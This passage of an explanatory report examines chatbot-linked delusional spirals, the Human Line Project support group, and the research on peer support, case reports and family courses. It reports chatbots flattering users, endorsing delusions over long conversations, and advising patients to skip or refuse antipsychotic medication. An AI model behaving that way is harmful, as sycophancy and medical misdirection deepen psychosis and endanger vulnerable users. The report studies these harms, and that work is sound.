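Brisson's relative came home from hospital in mid-April 2025. In November 2025, Brisson told Patriquin that the man now understood the chatbot's part in his psychosis and was proud that his story had inspired the project. But he had found it hard to give up the "profound connection" he had felt, and still used ChatGPT occasionally. By July 2026 he was in recovery but deeply ashamed. Brisson told The Hustle that some emptiness remained, and perhaps "some craving, or some wish that it was real".

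He no longer believed the chatbot was sentient, but he still missed it. This longing may help explain why some members go back to their chatbots for days at a time after joining.

Small has also kept using chatbots, with her own rules. When she feels one drawing her in, she forces it back into what she calls "assistant mode". This has apparently worked so far, though it depends on her noticing in time. Habits formed during a spiral can also continue after the person stops believing the delusion. Months after his spiral ended, Brooks still said "we" and "us" when he talked about what he and the chatbot had done.

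The practical damage remains after a person gives up the belief, and it takes longer to repair. Thomas went home in August 2025 with a relative's help, and that December he was looking for work and trying to sell the van to pay back his family. Alary became estranged from family and friends.

Some people never give up their delusions. Active spiralers write to Brooks to say he was right all along, and they treat his recovery as the mistake. He hopes they have people around them in person, but says the chatbot has often come between them and those people.

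### Spiritual and scientific delusions

Moderators find spiritual, religious and conspiratorial delusions harder to shift than scientific ones, because nobody can test them in the same way. Dex and Marie each have a relative whose spiritual attachment to a chatbot has lasted, which fits this view.

Small's case fits it less well. Her delusion was about past lives and a destined soulmate, but it included a time and a place, so it could be proved wrong. She believed in past lives before she used ChatGPT, and she still does. To recover, she had to give up the chatbot's claims about her life, but she could keep her other beliefs.

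Evidence does not always end scientific delusions. Tom Millar, a former correctional officer from Sudbury, Ontario, thought he had found a new theory of the Big Bang. According to Milton, he realised it was nonsense only in October 2025, after his wife left him. James believed that ChatGPT was conscious, a claim with no simple test. He stopped believing it when he read that the same thing had happened to someone else.

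The subject of the belief may matter less than whether it leads to a prediction that the person cares about and can check. There are too few detailed accounts to settle this. The moderators may also see a skewed sample. If people with spiritual delusions seldom join, the group will know them mostly through relatives whose efforts have failed.

### Whose accounts are missing

The best-documented accounts come from people with a role in the group. Brooks, Small, Nicholls, James and Dex are all moderators, and Brooks is also an employee and a plaintiff. On her own page, Small calls herself an "AI Emotional Safety Strategist" and lists her media interviews. This doesn't make their accounts untrue, but people who found the group useless are unlikely to have stayed to run it.

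Reporters have been able to check parts of these stories. CNN reviewed Brooks's conversations and saw chat logs from James, and Small shared transcripts with two broadcasters. Chat logs can confirm what a chatbot wrote and roughly when a belief ended, but not what helped in the months that followed. CNN also joined the group's Discord chat but did not independently confirm the stories it found there.

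The members' accounts are good evidence of what they value in the group and, where documents exist, of the order of events. But they don't show how much the group itself helped, because other things changed at the same time. Brooks and Small had therapists, and a relative helped Thomas get home. ChatGPT also changed. OpenAI says GPT-5, released in August 2025, cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%, so a member who went back to the chatbot that autumn may have received less encouragement than before.

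Several of these accounts come only from relatives. Brisson speaks for his relative, Dex for his wife, Marie for her mother and the retired woman for her son. Dex's wife might not agree that she was in a spiral. The accounts also leave out people who joined and left without saying why, people the moderators turned away, and people who recovered without hearing of the group.

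## What research on affected people and on similar support shows

Researchers at Stanford University have published three studies involving people from support groups for delusional spirals. The studies describe the spirals but did not measure whether support helped anyone recover. The evidence on that question is indirect and comes from doctors' reports on single patients and trials of similar help for people with other problems.

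### Studies of support-group members

*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with people who had been through a spiral. The interviews began in November 2025, and the team had interviewed fifteen people by 8 April 2026, but the published findings cover only the first nine. The researchers found them through "an online community" of people with experience of spirals. Their poster does not name the community, but it is probably the Human Line group. Jared Moore, one of the team, also led the chat-log study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, for which the project supplied some of the logs. That paper mentions interviews with "many of these same participants" in parallel work.

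Looking back, participants used blunt language, including "stupid" and "I was just wrong". They gave different explanations of what was responsible, including the chatbot "planting seeds of grandiosity" and a "midlife crisis".

They also differed over what to do about chatbots afterwards. One participant had taken up activities that "have nothing to do with technology". Another said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." A third quotation describes trying to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. This is risky because a sycophantic chatbot may supply whichever explanation its user prefers. A handful of quotations can't show how common each choice is, and a single interview can't show whether people who kept using chatbots were more likely to relapse.

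For the chat-log study, Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 users. Some users sent their logs through an online survey, and the project passed on others with identifying details removed. The researchers had a language model label each message using 28 categories and checked a sample of the labels by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. This figure describes only conversations with signs of delusion, because the team left out other logs and had no comparison group of ordinary users. They also had no diagnoses or mental health outcomes for the participants.

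*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used 390,447 messages from Human Line members and people referred by media contacts. It also had 19 participants, almost certainly the same ones. The researchers compared two statistical models of the conversations. In one, the user and the chatbot each influence what the other writes next. In the other, the chatbot echoes the user's delusions but doesn't influence the user. The two-way model fitted the messages far better.

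In a study by Mehta and colleagues, a user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted longer. Over a whole conversation, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it. Leaving the conversation may therefore remove something that keeps the delusion going. The study did not address whether talking to other people provides any additional benefit. Mehta and colleagues caution that their method shows which messages tend to precede others but cannot prove cause, and that their labels describe what people wrote rather than how firmly they believed it.

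The three studies share so many participants that they are best treated as one sample of perhaps two or three dozen people. All were willing to share painful material with researchers, and many had already found a support group.

### Patients who needed medical treatment

Psychiatrists have begun to publish case reports, which, unlike the support-group studies, describe treatment and how the patient fared. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media carried coded messages about a mission. Six weeks on the antipsychotic paliperidone had helped him little. Then a peer-support worker gained his trust and learned that he spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot had affirmed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

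The clinical team switched him to long-acting injections so he no longer had to decide about medication every day. In four weekly sessions, they taught him how chatbots work and why they agree so readily. They also drew up a safety plan with him. He would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only for short supervised tasks. An in-person peer group for social anxiety would become his main source of support. Over about three months, he became less convinced of his delusions, attended social groups more and used the chatbot less.

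A peer noticed what the doctors had missed, which is a strong argument for involving peers. But the man's stability closely tracked whether he accepted the injections, and the peer group was only one of several changes made at about the same time. We can't tell from his case how he would have done with the group alone.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe, after a long stretch without sleep, that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. In hospital she took the antipsychotic cariprazine, and after seven days she went home, free of delusions. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the stimulant she took for ADHD, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after travel had again cut into her sleep, the delusion returned. She spent three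 more days in hospital and recovered on cariprazine.

Any of those changes could have contributed to the relapse, so it can't be attributed to the chatbot with confidence. The timing still matters for judging members' accounts, because anyone who interviewed her two months after her first hospital stay would have counted her as recovered. She also understood how language models work before any of this happened, so such knowledge isn't always enough to protect users, though Yang and colleagues suggest that a simple message about AI literacy might help protect them.

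*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the third patient, a man in his 30s who had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He had slept about five hours in six nights when his partner and a friend brought him to an emergency department. He refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, partly on ChatGPT's advice. Doctors judged him unable to decide about admission for himself and detained him. On the ward he agreed to take the drug, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". His sleep and insight improved within two weeks. He then spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he stopped the olanzapine, continued with group therapy and recovered.

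His doctors, Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin, consider the drugs a more likely cause than the chatbot. People who cared about him were already telling him that something was wrong, and he later wrote that he had begun "ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors". Hearing the same thing from more people on a Discord call would probably not have changed his mind that week. He needed sleep, medical tests and somewhere safe to stay.

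Case reports overrepresent illness this severe, because psychiatrists write about the patients who reach them. Many people in the support groups never went to hospital, and some may never have needed medication. But the three cases show that some people need a doctor urgently, and that a moderator who hears that someone has gone days without sleep, used drugs heavily or stopped taking their medication has good reason to send them to one.

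### Peers alongside clinicians, and peers alone

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas advise clinicians to accept that a chatbot relationship matters to the patient, while gently moving the patient's reliance towards other people. This is close to Brooks's view that human connection is the cure. But the two psychiatrists describe peers working within a clinical team that can prescribe drugs and notice when the drugs fail, and they do not discuss groups that run without such a team.

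Specialist services for early psychosis tend to use peers in the same way. *Using a Learning Health System to Integrate Peer Support*, a research protocol from Quebec, where the Human Line Project is based, lists programmes in Australia and the United States that have added peer workers with structured training and supervision. It is less clear how much supervision matters. Lee and Yu (2024), in *Effectiveness of Peer Support Programs for Severe Mental Illness*, examined 16 randomised trials with 4,008 participants and wrote that nobody had yet systematically reviewed the supervision of peer supporters.

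The main argument against peers working alone is safety. Croke, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Digital peer support interventions for people with mental health conditions*, warn that people in any kind of mental health programme may get worse or become dependent on it, and that these risks may be greater where the helpers have no clinical training. Only five of the 29 studies they reviewed reported on safety. The harms in those five included suicide attempts or self-injury, but no deaths were linked to the programmes. Suicidal thoughts are a risk in the Human Line group too, as Brooks's account shows.

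In the same review, programmes run by peers alone reduced depression slightly more than those run jointly by peers and professionals, though the difference could be due to chance. This counts in favour of groups like the Human Line's, but the finding concerns depression rather than delusions, and some of the peer-run programmes included trained counsellors.

### Trials of online peer support

Croke and colleagues come closest to answering whether online peer support works in general. The 29 controlled studies they reviewed had 5,825 participants aged 16 or over, all with a confirmed or probable mental health condition and living outside hospital. Most compared peer support with usual care, an enhanced form of usual care or a waiting list.

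The review reports its results as standardised mean differences, which are gaps between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, each difference can be converted into the share of supported people who did better than the average person in the comparison group. That share would be 50% if support had no effect.

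| Outcome | Studies | Improvement in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | Share doing better than the average comparison participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10 | 0.47 (0.27 to 0.68) | 68% |
| Depression | 22 | 0.28 (0.14 to 0.42) | 61% |
| Personal recovery | 9 | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.35) | 59% |
| Social functioning | 16 | 0.18 (0.07 to 0.29) | 57% |
| Quality of life | 7 | 0.14 (0.02 to 0.26) | 56% |

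These gains are modest but fairly robust. Thirteen of the 29 studies had a high risk of bias, but the results for depression and anxiety barely changed when the reviewers excluded them. The gains also match what Human Line members say they get from the group, mostly relief from shame and loneliness.

The review is much less informative about delusions, because its pooled results for symptoms cover only depression and anxiety. Nine of the studies included people with serious mental illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and most of the others covered common conditions such as depression. The reviewers searched for studies published up to January 2025, before the Human Line Project existed, so few, if any, of the participants are likely to have been spiralers. A spiraler who has never had a diagnosis may respond better to peer support than someone with a long illness, or may recover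 without it.

Peer support had no clear effect on whether people engaged with treatment. The six studies disagreed so widely that the true effect could be large in either direction, so they don't show that joining a peer group leads people to a doctor. Few studies followed people for a year or more. Those that did found that some gains lasted, but professionals had helped to run all of those programmes.

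Research on support for people with psychosis has had mixed results. The Quebec protocol cites a meta-analysis that found a small but significant effect of peer support on clinical and functional recovery. But Croke and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis of digital programmes for schizophrenia that found no significant effect on symptoms, functioning or quality of life. Where those programmes offered human support, it usually came from clinicians or facilitators rather than peers. Asher, Rapiya and colleagues (2024), in *Peer-led recovery groups for people with psychosis in South Africa (PRIZE)*, tested a format closer to the Human Line's, but theirs was a feasibility trial, designed mainly to find out whether a full trial is practical.

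Online groups for people who hear voices seem an even closer match, but one of their benefits does not apply to spiralers. *It Was Like a Little Family* (Sears, 2026) reports on a British study in which such groups reduced isolation and helped members imagine a more hopeful future. They also helped members develop more positive relationships with their voices, which is sensible for people who may have to live with them for years. But a spiraler can close the chatbot, and Human Line moderators worry when a newcomer still speaks of it with reverence.

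### LEAP and courses for families

Group members use a four-step method called LEAP. Psychwire, a website for mental health professionals, calls it "an evidence-based communication skill set" that draws partly on cognitive therapy and motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. Good results for those methods would not show that LEAP works, especially when the people using it are relatives at home rather than trained therapists in a clinic.

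Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Effects of Motivational Interview-Based Cognitive Therapy in Patients With Schizophrenia*, tested a related therapy that combines motivational interviewing with cognitive therapy. They randomly assigned 120 patients in northern Taiwan, 61 of whom received the therapy, and measured whether patients took their medication, how well they understood their illness and how severe their symptoms were. All the patients had a diagnosis and were already in contact with psychiatric services. A husband trying LEAP on a wife who talks to spirits through ChatGPT is in a very different position, because she has no diagnosis and is not in contact with those services.

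LEAP's basic approach may still be sound. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. The team treating the 19-year-old talked about the harm Noah's advice had done to his health instead of debating whether Noah was right, and he accepted the injections. According to Psychwire, LEAP similarly aims to change what people do, such as taking medicine, without first getting them to agree that they are ill. A fair test of LEAP for spirals would therefore look at whether the person slept more, spent less time with the chatbot or agreed to see a doctor, as well as whether the belief went away.

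Family support has been tested more directly. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, offers relatives of mentally ill adults a free course called Family-to-Family, with 12 classes taught by other relatives. *Outcomes of a Randomized Study of a Peer-Taught Family-to-Family Education Program* (Dixon, Lucksted and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial that randomly assigned 318 people in five Maryland counties to start the course at once or wait at least three months. Those who were waiting could use any other support, so the trial compared the course with the help families would ordinarily find.

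According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, people who took the course had less anxiety, coped better with problems and with their own emotions, and reported that their families functioned better. The trial did not settle whether their ill relatives benefited, which the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) listed as a question for further research.

The trial makes the similar accounts of Dex, Marie and the retired woman more believable, because it was a randomised comparison and found relief for relatives. However, the Maryland families took a fixed three-month course with lectures and exercises. The Human Line groups are open-ended, and some relatives there are living with a crisis that nobody has diagnosed.

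### How screening can make a group look effective

Screening probably favours applicants who already have doubts, and an invented example shows how much this could distort a success rate.

Suppose 100 people in or just out of a spiral contact a group, and 60 of them already doubt their delusion. Without any help, 80% of the doubters (48 people) and 10% of the others (four people) would recover, for a total of 52. If the group admits only the 60 doubters and has no effect on them, 48 will still recover. The group can then truthfully report an 80% success rate, which is 28 percentage points higher than the 52% for everyone who made contact, entirely because of whom it admitted.

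By the same arithmetic, an effective programme can look ineffective. If another group took only the 40 people without doubts and raised their recovery rate from 10% to 30%, eight more people would recover, but its 30% success rate would still look poor beside the first group's 80%.

Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing similar groups, for example by randomly choosing which doubters join at once and which wait, as the Maryland trial did with families. Small effects would still be hard to detect. If membership raised recovery among doubters from 80% to 85%, a trial would need about 900 people in each arm to have a good chance of finding the difference. The Human Line groups had about 400 members in July 2026, many of them friends and family. A trial that measured loneliness or distress on a scale could need fewer people, about 200 in each arm if the effect were as large as the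 one Croke and colleagues found for depression.
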